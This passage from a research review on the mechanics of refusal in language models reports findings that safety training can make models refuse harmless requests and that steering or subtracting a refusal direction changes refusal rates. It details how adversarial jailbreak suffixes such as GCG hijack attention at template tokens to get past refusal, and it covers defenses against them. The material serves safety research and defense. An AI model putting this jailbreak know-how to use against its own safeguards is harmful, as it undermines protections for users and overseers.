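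Khindkar and Povarova then switched off the 250 features most associated with harm at layer 31. The model had formally refused all 20 harmful requests. Afterward it formally refused 15, deflected 3 and did neither on 2. Some replies changed from first-person refusals ("I cannot provide instructions") to third-person warnings, such as a statement that the request was dangerous. The same intervention at layer 20 left 14 formal refusals, 1 deflection and 5 replies that were neither. These results hint that the middle layer (20) affects whether the model refuses and the late layer (31) affects how it refuses, but the results for the two layers differ by only a few replies.

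A larger effect came from adding a harm direction at layer 20 to prompts that asked about the model's own system prompt. The model was already refusing or deflecting these prompts. Without the direction, its replies contained 2.55 safety-related expressions, such as "harmful" or "illegal", per 100 tokens. At the highest strength they contained 10.37, while random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model kept refusing, but began explaining that sharing the information could cause harm. The expressions counted include stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects a more formulaic style.

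The wording changes in the late layers, but the middle of the network can control it. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction at layer 25, 28 or 31, the text broke down at lower strengths than when they added it at layer 20, possibly because fewer layers remained to process the added vector before it reached the vocabulary. Most of their experiments used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and they examined features at three of the 42 layers.

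### Carrying a harm signal through generation

A transformer runs once for each token it generates, so it can also build a refusal over many tokens. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* tested this in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Groups of expert networks replace most of its MLP layers.

In a single forward pass, adding the harm direction at layer 10 raised the log-probability of refusal tokens, measured with the logit lens, by 1.70 at that layer. The increase was 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14. At the output, refusal tokens were slightly less likely than without the direction. The paper describes this as a decay within about two layers, although nearly all of the increase remained at layer 12.

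When the researchers added the same direction again at every generation step, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4 percent of harmless ones. With a random direction of equal size, it refused about 13 percent of the harmful requests. The researchers conclude that a refusal in this model develops over the course of generation rather than in a single pass. Each new token changes the text that the model processes next, so a small push toward caution can accumulate in the text even if it fades within each pass.

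The failure of the single pass is weaker evidence than the success of the repeated one. The log-probability of the refusal tokens at the output was about −38 without the added direction and −40 with it, so the model was probably not at a point where a reply could begin with a refusal. This is unsurprising, because Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning first. The researchers repeated other parts of the study on a second mixture-of-experts model, but without reasoning, so the result about generation comes from Sarvam-30B alone.

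They also estimated each component's total effect on the refusal token's score in Sarvam-30B by multiplying the component's output by the gradient of that score. The expert block in the last layer contributed +9.5 and the attention sublayer in the same layer −8.9, while all other layers were near zero. Halving that attention output made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had answered before, and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by only 9 percent. Doubling the expert block's output raised perplexity to 2.2 times its normal level and degraded the replies. The late attention in this model therefore suppresses refusal, which is consistent with the large negative attention contributions in the 18 models of Weng and colleagues.

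### When refusal appears in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long passage of thought before they answer, so a refusal could form at many positions. Weng and colleagues measured MLP refusal writing in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at the start of the reasoning, at three points inside it, and just before the first word of the visible answer. It stayed weak and did not accumulate during the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the answer. Attention showed no comparable increase.

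In Qwen3-8B, the value was at most 1.73 at the three points inside the reasoning and 18.72 at the start of the answer. The jump also appeared with every alternative word list in the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The jump does not require written reasoning, since with reasoning switched off, the median at the start of the answer was still 13.94 for MLP layers, compared with −1.47 for attention.

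The score for refusal words is bound to be low inside the reasoning, however, because the next token there is usually an ordinary word of the argument, not the start of a reply. *First Token Matters* (2026) shows this for the first token of the reasoning, where words such as "Okay" and "Alright" rose to the top of the ranking in the last layers, whether or not the model went on to give harmful instructions. A low score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model is already on course to refuse.

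A probe that does not depend on particular words partly supports the timeline. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, built it from the difference between Qwen3-4B's activations on requests it refused and on requests it answered. With reasoning switched off, the two groups separated clearly in the later layers at the empty reasoning block in the template. With reasoning on, the groups overlapped in the average over the reasoning tokens, although harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart. That average could hide a signal at a few decisive tokens.

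Yan and colleagues also identified heads, mostly in the lower layers, that attend to the empty block when the model processes a harmful request. Disabling them lowered the refusal scores more than disabling random heads did. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports the opposite effect in some reasoning models, where the refusal score falls suddenly at the last tokens before the answer, and traces the fall to a small number of attention heads that reduce refusal. Refusal can therefore strengthen or weaken around the start of the answer, depending on the model.

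A model's written reasoning can also determine, before the answer begins, whether it will refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Holding the reasoning text fixed made a model's decision to refuse or comply vary much less between attempts. In distilled models, which developers train on a stronger model's outputs, small differences in the reasoning's opening sentence could determine the decision.

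Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the influence of the text from that of the activations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They started with 100 harmful requests that the model refused, and subtracted the refusal direction under different conditions:

| Refusal direction subtracted | Reasoning text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
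| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Newly written during the intervention | 94% |
| No | Newly written during the intervention | 48% |

The intervention failed on most requests with the original reasoning in place, so the text appears to supply refusal signal that the subtraction does not remove. The last row gives the most direct evidence that the text matters, since replacing the reasoning without intervening on the activations changed the outcome for nearly half the requests.

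The 70 percent in the third row is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues did not include a run without reasoning or steering, so some of the increase may come from removing the reasoning rather than from combining that with steering. They noticed that the original reasoning often dwelt on ethical objections, which were missing from the reasoning written during the intervention. They did not check this pattern across all the samples or test whether removing those passages alone would change the reply.

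## How does safety training build the pathway?

A chat model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next token in text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example replies, including refusals. In preference optimization, it learns to favor the better of two replies, and in reinforcement learning it learns from rewards for good answers. Developers often publish both the base and finished models, so researchers can check which parts of the refusal pathway existed before safety training. Several of these comparisons suggest that a base model can already recognize harmful requests, and that post-training mainly links this recognition to refusal.

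### Base models already refuse some requests

The post *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90 and 3 percent. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a steering vector taken from the chat model's activations could cause or prevent refusal in the base model. The later layers of these base models could therefore already turn the vector into a refusal.

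Base models may have picked this up from web text, which now contains many ChatGPT replies, including refusals. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, did not follow the pattern of the other two models. This fits the explanation, but LLaMA 1 differs from them in other ways too.

Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that a base model's own refusal direction differs from the post-trained model's and transfers poorly to it, whereas a truthfulness direction was very similar in both models and transferred well. A base model may still respond to the chat model's refusal vector without writing that vector itself.

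### MLP layers write refusal more strongly after training

Weng and colleagues compared each of their 18 instruction-tuned models with its base version. They used the same linear probes for harmfulness and the same scores for refusal words as in their other experiments.

The probes could already separate harmful from harmless requests in the base models, and post-training did not systematically make them more accurate. Refusal writing changed much more. Total harm-selective writing rose in all 18 pairs for the MLP layers and in 12 for the attention sublayers. In base models, MLP layers wrote only 1.10 times as strongly toward refusal words as toward the control vocabularies, and after post-training this ratio was 4.20. For the attention sublayers, it rose from 0.77 to 1.63.

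After tuning, MLP layers also cancelled less of each other's writing. Their writing away from refusal fell from 0.78 to 0.32 times their writing toward it. The writing toward refusal moved to later layers, with the last quarter of the network supplying a median of 23 percent of it in base models and 64 percent in tuned ones.

The comparison changes the prompt format along with the training, however. Weng and colleagues gave each tuned model its chat template and measured just before the answer, but measured the base models at the last token of their input. They therefore also ran both versions of six models with the plain-text cue from the previous section, measuring at the same token:

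| Model | MLP refusal writing, base | MLP refusal writing, tuned | Share in last quarter, base | Share in last quarter, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.11 | 6.17 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.89 | 14.65 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.66 | 1.06 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.67 | 4.68 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 5.58 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.72 | 7.83 | 20% | 15% |

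Post-training increased MLP writing to the refusal direction in all six pairs, though only slightly in Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 2 9B. The share of this writing done in the last quarter of layers rose in only two pairs, and that shift toward the last layers seems to depend partly on the chat format.

The word lists may also exaggerate the difference between the base and tuned versions. The tuned version wrote more toward refusal with all four lists from the previous section, but those lists favor the phrasing of tuned models, so a base model that declined using different words would get a low score.

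### Moral content and refusal in OLMo-3's checkpoints

Along with the finished OLMo-3 7B, Ai2 published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* uses them to track the refusal direction and a set of three directions for moral content through training, since comparing two finished models cannot show when a change happened.

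The moral directions formed early in pretraining. Their cosine similarity with their final pretraining state was 0.869 at step 1,000 and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with the base model. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning did not rotate them further. A linear probe identified moral content with 100 percent accuracy at all 25 checkpoints, so the rotation did not remove the information.

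To find a precursor of the refusal direction, Reblitz-Richardson applied the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests to the base model. The precursor's cosine with the tuned model's refusal direction was only 0.155. Two unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.012 if activations varied equally in every direction. Because activations vary more in some directions than in others, a better comparison is with random directions matched to the model's actual variation, and 95 percent of those had a cosine below 0.070. The precursor's cosine is about twice that threshold, but the precursor is still almost perpendicular to the refusal direction.

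Noise in the estimates does not explain the low figure, because each direction came out almost the same when computed from different halves of the prompts (reliability 0.99). Over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into its final form without moving closer to the later refusal direction, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

Activations also vary little along the tuned direction, which ranks in the lowest tenth of comparable random directions by variance. The precursor ranked at the 37th percentile. This suggests that post-training put the refusal signal in a direction that the model used little for other purposes.

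Reblitz-Richardson's contrast between 0.155 for refusal and 0.999 for moral content overstates the difference. The 0.999 comes from comparing two stages of pretraining, and the refusal precursor also settled during pretraining. Across post-training, the equivalent figure for moral content is 0.757. The two measurements also use different tokens. The moral directions come from the words of the text, while the refusal direction and its precursor come from a template token that had no special role for the base model. Some of the change in the refusal direction may therefore reflect the model learning to use that token.

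### How supervised fine-tuning could create a single direction

Nearly all of the change in the moral directions came with supervised fine-tuning, and the same appears to be true of the refusal direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined the published training stages of OLMo 2 1B. The base model had a negligible refusal signal. Supervised fine-tuning gave it a working refusal direction, which the later stages largely kept.

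*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tested the later stages in four model families by adding a refusal vector from the supervised checkpoint to models trained further. The vector still worked after every training method except one, which amplified a steering vector during training. So the later models generally still respond to the vector, but their components may not write exactly the same one.

Labunets also proposes a reason why training on thousands of different harmful requests would produce one shared direction. Suppose the correct first token of a refusal is $r$, and let $h$ be the final activation that the model compares with the vocabulary. Training lowers the loss $-\log p(r)$, and the change to $h$ that lowers it fastest is

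$$\Delta h = \gamma \Big( u_r - \sum_{t} p(t)\, u_t \Big)$$

where $u_t$ is the learned vector of token $t$, $p(t)$ its current probability and $\gamma$ the step size. The change moves $h$ toward the refusal token's vector and away from a weighted average of the tokens the model currently predicts. If most refusals in the training data begin with "I", most harmful requests contribute a push toward the same vector $u_r$, whatever their topic.

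Labunets measures how concentrated the targets are with a quantity called stable rank, which for the first tokens is

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. If 80 percent begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25. If five openings are equally common, it is 5. In OLMo 2 1B, the activation changes from this kind of training partly matched the directions in which the finished model separates harmful from harmless requests. More varied openings were associated with less concentrated changes and with refusals that were harder to suppress by erasing one vector.

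The formula describes an ideal change to the activation, whereas training changes the weights, which then alter activations on many prompts at once. The match in the experiments was also only partial, and Labunets studied a single small model. The explanation is still useful because it makes the testable prediction that the wording of refusals in the training data should affect the shape of the refusal signal, even if the harmful requests stay the same.

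### Does training add only the link?

The probes of Weng and colleagues give the most direct support for the idea that recognition comes first, but a probe shows only that information is present in a module's output, not that any later component uses it. Harmful and harmless requests in JailbreakBench have similar wording but differ in some words, so a probe on a base model may separate them by vocabulary. The tuned model could reach the same accuracy with a representation that is more useful for refusal.

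Post-training also changes the representations. It rotated the moral directions in OLMo-3, and in the 18 pairs it made harmfulness harder to decode from the MLP layers' outputs. Neither result shows that the model got better or worse at recognizing harm, but they rule out the simplest version of the idea, in which training changes nothing before the link.

Some form of the link also exists before safety training, at least in base models that refuse about half of harmful requests. Weng and colleagues ran their attention swaps only on tuned models, so they did not measure how much of the link base models already had. Running the same swaps on a base model would show whether harm information from attention already moves the refusal score there, but more weakly. For now, there is stronger evidence that post-training greatly strengthens the link and makes it more specific than that it creates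 the link.

### Different training methods produce different circuits

The comparisons so far did not separate post-training methods, which can leave different components responsible for refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B from their base versions with three methods. These were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the same fine-tuning with written reasoning before each reply about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

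On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that includes several kinds of jailbreak, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 65.5 percent of prompts. That share fell to 34.3 percent with supervised fine-tuning, 6.7 percent with added reasoning and 1.2 percent with ORPO. All three safety-trained versions also refused many more harmless requests than the base model.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues measured the necessity score $N_c$ on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They used the score of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token as $M$. A positive $N_c$ means a component supports refusal, and a negative $N_c$ means it works against it. They first patched the whole residual stream at each layer and chose the five layers with the largest effects. Within those layers, they selected five attention heads with a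 fast gradient-based approximation, then patched the heads and the MLP layers exactly.

They also tested how stable each ranking of components was by repeating it on 1,000 random resamples of the prompt pairs. A stability of 1 means that the ranking never changed:

| Model | Training method | Top component | Effect on refusal | Ranking stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | Layer 30, head 25 | −0.33 | 0.75 |
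| Llama 3.1 8B | With reasoning | Layer 31, MLP | +0.90 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO | Layer 29, MLP | Spread over MLP layers | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Supervised | Layer 40, MLP | Similar for all components | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | With reasoning | Layer 39, MLP | −0.44 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ORPO | Layer 38, MLP | Similar for all components | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | Layer 32, MLP | Toward refusal | 0.79 |
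| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | Layer 31, MLP | −0.36 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | Layer 32, MLP | +0.48 | 0.87 |

In Llama, the strongest component after supervised fine-tuning was an attention head that suppresses refusal. The same head had an effect of −0.20 with added reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO, where MLP layers mattered more. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave every tested component a similar positive effect, between 0.24 and 0.47. Adding reasoning produced a few strong MLP layers, some promoting refusal and some suppressing it. In Qwen, MLP layers had the strongest effects with all three methods.

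In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that learning to reason about safety produces a different kind of refusal computation.

The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the training method. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. At least in Gemma and Qwen, the models trained with reasoning also wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers had to remove that text to compare the answers.

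The search also favors late MLP layers. Patching the whole stream late in the network replaces nearly everything the model has computed, so those layers get high scores almost automatically. Heads that recognize harm earlier in the network never reach the second step. The result therefore shows how the methods differ near the output, but not whether they also change how the model gathers evidence of harm.

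Chance differences between runs are another concern, because two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model gave different refusal decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

### The pretraining run matters too

The starting model influences what safety training produces, even when the safety training data are the same. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 one-billion-parameter base models, pretrained with three random seeds for each of 25 data mixtures. They safety-trained each base model twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

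Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, then correlated these rates between models. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for two from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for two trained on different data. A model's weak points therefore depend heavily on chance details of its pretraining run. The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. Because they measured replies and not components, the experiment does not show that the refusal circuits themselves differ.

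In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of transformers with only two layers. The models learned to copy either the first or the last token of a short string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining. Others saw mostly one task at first, and the mixture gradually became equal.

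The order of training changed how the models solved the tasks. In models with balanced training, replacing the output of the second attention layer with its average reduced accuracy to 52 percent on copying the first token and 43 percent on copying the last, so both tasks depended on that layer. In models with staggered training, the same replacement reduced accuracy to 2 percent on the first-token task but left it at 99 percent on the last-token task, which depended mainly on the second MLP layer.

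Bruijns and colleagues then trained the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Models with balanced training also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep, at least early in refusal training, while models with staggered training mostly did not. Activation patching showed that refusal used the components that had previously solved the tasks. Refusal used the second attention layer in the balanced models, and both that layer and the MLP layer in the staggered models.

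This may explain why safety training makes some chat models refuse harmless requests. If a model handles harmful and harmless requests with the same components, training it to refuse the harmful ones can make it refuse harmless ones too. The evidence is limited even for the small models, because only 22 of the 100 with balanced training learned both tasks well enough to include, compared with all 100 of the other models. Two copying tasks are also much easier to separate than the many overlapping kinds of request a chat model receives, and Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far the effect extends to larger models.

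## How do adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction?

An adversarial suffix is usually gibberish and sits between the harmful request and the closing template tokens. Because it comes after the request, it cannot change the vectors at the request tokens at any layer. It can influence the first word of the reply only through attention at the template tokens, either by reducing the information they draw from the request or by adding information from the suffix itself.

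### One suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat

Arditi and colleagues studied a single suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refuses from the safety benchmarks JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes control for the effect of adding any text after the request. For comparison, they also ran 128 harmless requests from Alpaca.

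"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at each layer. The similarity was high for harmful requests without a suffix and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

The eight attention heads that wrote most to the refusal direction on harmful requests, as measured by direct attribution, wrote far less to it with the adversarial suffix than with no suffix or a random one. These heads normally attend from the last token mainly to the request, but with the adversarial suffix, much of that attention went to the suffix instead, a shift called attention hijacking.

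The signal fell to its level on harmless prompts, not to zero. This fits Siu and colleagues' finding that MLP layers in other models produce a steady background signal, which should remain when the attention heads lose access to the request.

Arditi and colleagues said their analysis covered only one model and one suffix and did not fully explain the mechanism. They also did not test whether returning the heads' attention to the request would make them write the signal again.

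### The same drop with thousands of suffixes

Other suffixes also lower the refusal signal. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four chat models, 100 for each harmful request in JailbreakBench. They then tested every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

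For each combination, they measured how far the suffix moved the activation at the end of the prompt away from the refusal direction, and how far it moved the activation in all directions perpendicular to it. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted whether the attack worked from these two shifts, their interactions, and the strength of the refusal signal without a suffix:

| Model | Shift away from refusal | Perpendicular shift | Refusal signal without suffix |
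|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.05 | 0.29 | −1.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.45 | −0.78 | −4.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.61 | −0.28 | −1.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.06 | 0.53 | −0.18 (not significant) |

Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when the property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. A value of 3.05 multiplies the odds by about 21, and a value of 1.06 by about 3. The shift away from refusal had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the strength of the original signal mattered more. The perpendicular shift had a smaller effect, whose sign differed between models.

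These are correlations, and a strong one is unsurprising because the measurement comes just before the model starts its reply. The regression confirms that successful suffixes lower the signal in several models, but does not show how.

### How a suffix can take attention from the request

A head computes a score for each token it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

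$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens, so a new token with a high score lowers the weights of all other tokens even if their scores stay the same.

In a hypothetical example, an attention head operates at the last template token, and the request, the suffix and the template are simplified to one token each. The head would write 5 units along the refusal direction if it attended only to the request, and it writes nothing in response to the suffix or the template.

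| Token | Score | Weight without suffix | Weight with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 2 | 73% | 11% |
| Template | 1 | 27% | 4% |
| Suffix | 4 | none | 84% |
| **Refusal written** | | **3.7** | **0.6** |

Without the suffix, the request's attention weight is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 7.4/10.1 = 0.73. The suffix adds $e^4$, or 54.6, to the denominator, so the weight drops to 7.4/64.7 = 0.11. As a result, what the head writes along the refusal direction falls from 0.73 × 5 = 3.7 to 0.11 × 5 = 0.6.

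The request still has an attention score of 2, and the head would still turn it into 5 units of refusal if the request got full attention. In the terms of Elhage and colleagues, the suffix has changed the outcome of the QK circuit, which sets the attention weights, while the OV circuit receives the same vector from the request as before. The suffix can therefore suppress refusal without disguising the request, as long as it gets a higher attention score.

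In a real model, a suffix can also lower the request's own attention score. That score depends on the template token's query vector, and in later layers the template token carries information that earlier heads copied from the suffix.

A longer suffix also adds more to the softmax denominator. Twenty suffix tokens with a score of 1 each add 20 × 2.7 = 54, almost exactly as much as one token with a score of 4. Any long text after the request could therefore dilute attention to it, so a random suffix of equal length is a better control than no suffix.

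### Blocking and restoring the suffix's influence

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) is a much larger study of attention hijacking. It examined suffixes from GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a widely used attack that searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It used about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each made for a single harmful request, and 100 each for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma suffixes are not 1,200 independent examples, because they came from 300 separate searches, with extra ones taken from intermediate stages.

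Combining the Gemma suffixes with 741 harmful requests gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it fulfilled the request, and the researchers counted 0.65 or more as a success and 0.35 or less as a failure. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, although each was made for only one, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

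To find how the suffixes act, Ben-Tov and colleagues applied attention knockout to 1,000 successful attacks. They blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix in every layer, then counted how many attacks failed. Blocking the closing template tokens made the attacks fail almost every time, while blocking other tokens, such as the first words of the model's agreement, did so only occasionally.

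Part of this result follows from the architecture. If the template tokens cannot attend to the suffix, they compute almost what they would have computed without it, differing only because they come later in the prompt. The first word of the reply should then begin a refusal, as it does without a suffix. The generated words could still attend to the suffix directly, so it could have influenced the reply later, but this rarely made the attack succeed.

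A harder test was to start the model's reply with an agreeing phrase, a technique called prefilling. Prefilling often gets past refusal without any suffix, and adding the suffixes made it work better. For most suffixes, blocking the template tokens' attention to the suffix still made more than 60 percent of these attacks fail. The suffix therefore does more at the template tokens than produce an agreeable opening.

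The researchers also tested the reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks, which used either a random suffix or an unsuccessful GCG suffix, with successful attacks on the same requests. In each failed run, they replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens in all layers with those from the successful run, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. Also replacing the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply made slightly more of them succeed.

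So the attention output at a few template tokens is enough for most attacks to work. But neither experiment shows whether the suffix acts there by adding its own contribution, by drawing attention away from the request, or both. Blocking attention to the suffix removes anything it contributes and also returns its share of the attention to the request. In the invented head, this raises the request's weight from 11 back to 73 percent and the head's write from 0.6 to 3.7. Patching also transfers both changes, because the attention output includes what the heads copied from every token.

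### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. Let $n$ be that token, $T$ a group of earlier tokens, and $a_n^{\ell}$ the combined output of all the heads in layer $\ell$. The dominance score of $T$ is

$$\hat D_T^{\ell} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i\in T}\sum_h A_{ni}^{\ell,h}\, W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\, x_i^{\ell-1}\right)\cdot a_n^{\ell}}{\lVert a_n^{\ell}\rVert^2}$$

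where $h$ runs over the heads and layer normalization is left out. The bracket contains everything the heads copy from $T$. The score is the share of the total output that this supplies, measured along the total's own direction, so the scores of all the tokens add up to 1.

Suppose the heads in one layer copy (1, 0) from the request, (3, 4) from the suffix, and nothing from anywhere else. The total is (4, 4), which has a squared length of 32. The suffix's score is (3 × 4 + 4 × 4)/32 = 0.875, and the request's is (1 × 4)/32 = 0.125. A group's score is negative if its contribution points against the total, which can push another group's score above 1.

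When a successful GCG suffix followed one harmful request, the request's contribution to Gemma's attention output shrank from about layer 7 onward, and the suffix dominated that output above layer 15 of 26. Neither happened with a random suffix.

The researchers then averaged the score over the upper half of the network for 30 harmful requests and six kinds of suffix: GCG suffixes, random words or characters, irrelevant factual sentences, style instructions, forceful demands for a harmless opening such as a greeting, and hand-written demands that the model agree and comply. GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times those of the other kinds, including the hand-written attacks, and the request's score was much lower. The pattern was similar with scores averaged over all layers, and GCG suffixes also stood out when they followed harmless instructions.

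The dominance score does not involve the refusal direction. With the earlier invented direction $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the suffix vector (3, 4) adds 5 units of refusal. If the suffix instead contributed (4, −3), it would add none, yet its dominance would be 0.85, almost the same as before. A high score therefore means that the suffix supplies most of what the heads write at that token, whether or not this lowers refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues left open how the mechanism relates to known directions in the residual stream and what role MLP layers play.

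### Stronger hijackers work on more requests

Some suffixes work on far more requests than others, and the dominance score partly predicts which ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 350 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and averaged each suffix's dominance score over a set of harmful requests. They call this average hijacking strength and compared it with universality layer by layer.

The link was absent in the first and last layers and strongest in layers 18 to 21. At layer 20, the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.55 (95 percent interval 0.47 to 0.62). In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the link was strongest at layer 21, where the correlation was 0.62 (interval 0.46 to 0.74).

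Universal suffixes had higher hijacking scores even when the researchers compared only prompts that the model had refused, so the high scores are not simply a by-product of successful attacks. The relationship also held when they computed the score on a single randomly chosen harmful request. Hijacking strength is therefore a property of the suffix that can be measured before the model generates any text.

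With a correlation of 0.55, the ranking by hijacking strength accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in the ranking by universality (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The most universal suffixes were consistently strong hijackers, which suggests that strong hijacking is nearly necessary for a suffix to work widely, but not sufficient.

Two variants of the measure gave similar trends. One used only the largest attention weights from the template tokens to the suffix. The other replaced the total attention output in the formula with a single direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks on the same requests. The second variant comes closer to measuring what the suffix writes, though its direction comes from attack outcomes rather than the contrast between harmful and harmless requests that defines the refusal direction.

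### Weakening the strongest attention contributions

If hijacking drives the attacks, weakening it should make them fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with a defense that works without training or knowing where a suffix begins. It ranks all the contributions that attention heads copy from the user's message to the closing template tokens by attention weight, then scales the top 1 percent down to a tenth of their size.

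They tested each model on 1,500 GCG prompts, of which 60 percent had originally succeeded, 20 percent had failed and 20 percent were borderline. The initial success rate of 60 percent reflects how they assembled the set, so only the change in it is informative. They also checked ordinary performance with AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

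| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half in all three models, while ordinary performance fell by at most about 2 percentage points and replies to harmless instructions kept much of their original wording. The method affects only about one contribution in a hundred, so a few strong attention links seem to cause most of the attack's effect. However, the suffixes were made for the unprotected models, so the test does not show how well the defense would work against an attacker who took it into account.

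### Attention to the request in larger models

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for the same shift in models larger than the Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2 2B used in the earlier experiments. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For every head, they measured the share of the last token's attention that goes to the harmful request during an attack, and divided it by the share when the request appears without the attack. A ratio of 1 means the attack text takes no attention from the request. The invented head has a ratio of 0.11/0.73, or about 0.16.

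The ratio fell in all four models during GCG's search. In Gemma 2 9B, the median over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The starting value was already below 1 because even an unoptimized suffix takes some attention, as the softmax formula predicts, and the further fall came with optimization. Attention to the request also fell in attacks that rewrite a cover story around the request and in attacks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance. When the researchers replaced random parts of the attack text with a placeholder, attention to the request rose and the attacks succeeded less often.

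The median covers every head in the model, most of which probably have nothing to do with refusal. It shows that attention shifts away from the request across the network, but only the attribution experiment in Qwen 1.8B connects this shift to the heads that write the refusal direction.

Hu and colleagues also built a defense that sharpens attention by dividing the scores by a number below 1 before the softmax, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens of the prompt. This reduced attack success while largely preserving the quality of ordinary replies. But sharpening can also reduce attention to the request. If it doubles the scores in the invented head to 4, 2 and 8, the request's weight falls further, from 11 to 2 percent. The researchers recognize this possibility and suggest that when attention concentrates on the attack text, the model may lose track of the request and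 produce a harmless reply on another topic. The defense can then succeed without restoring the refusal signal.

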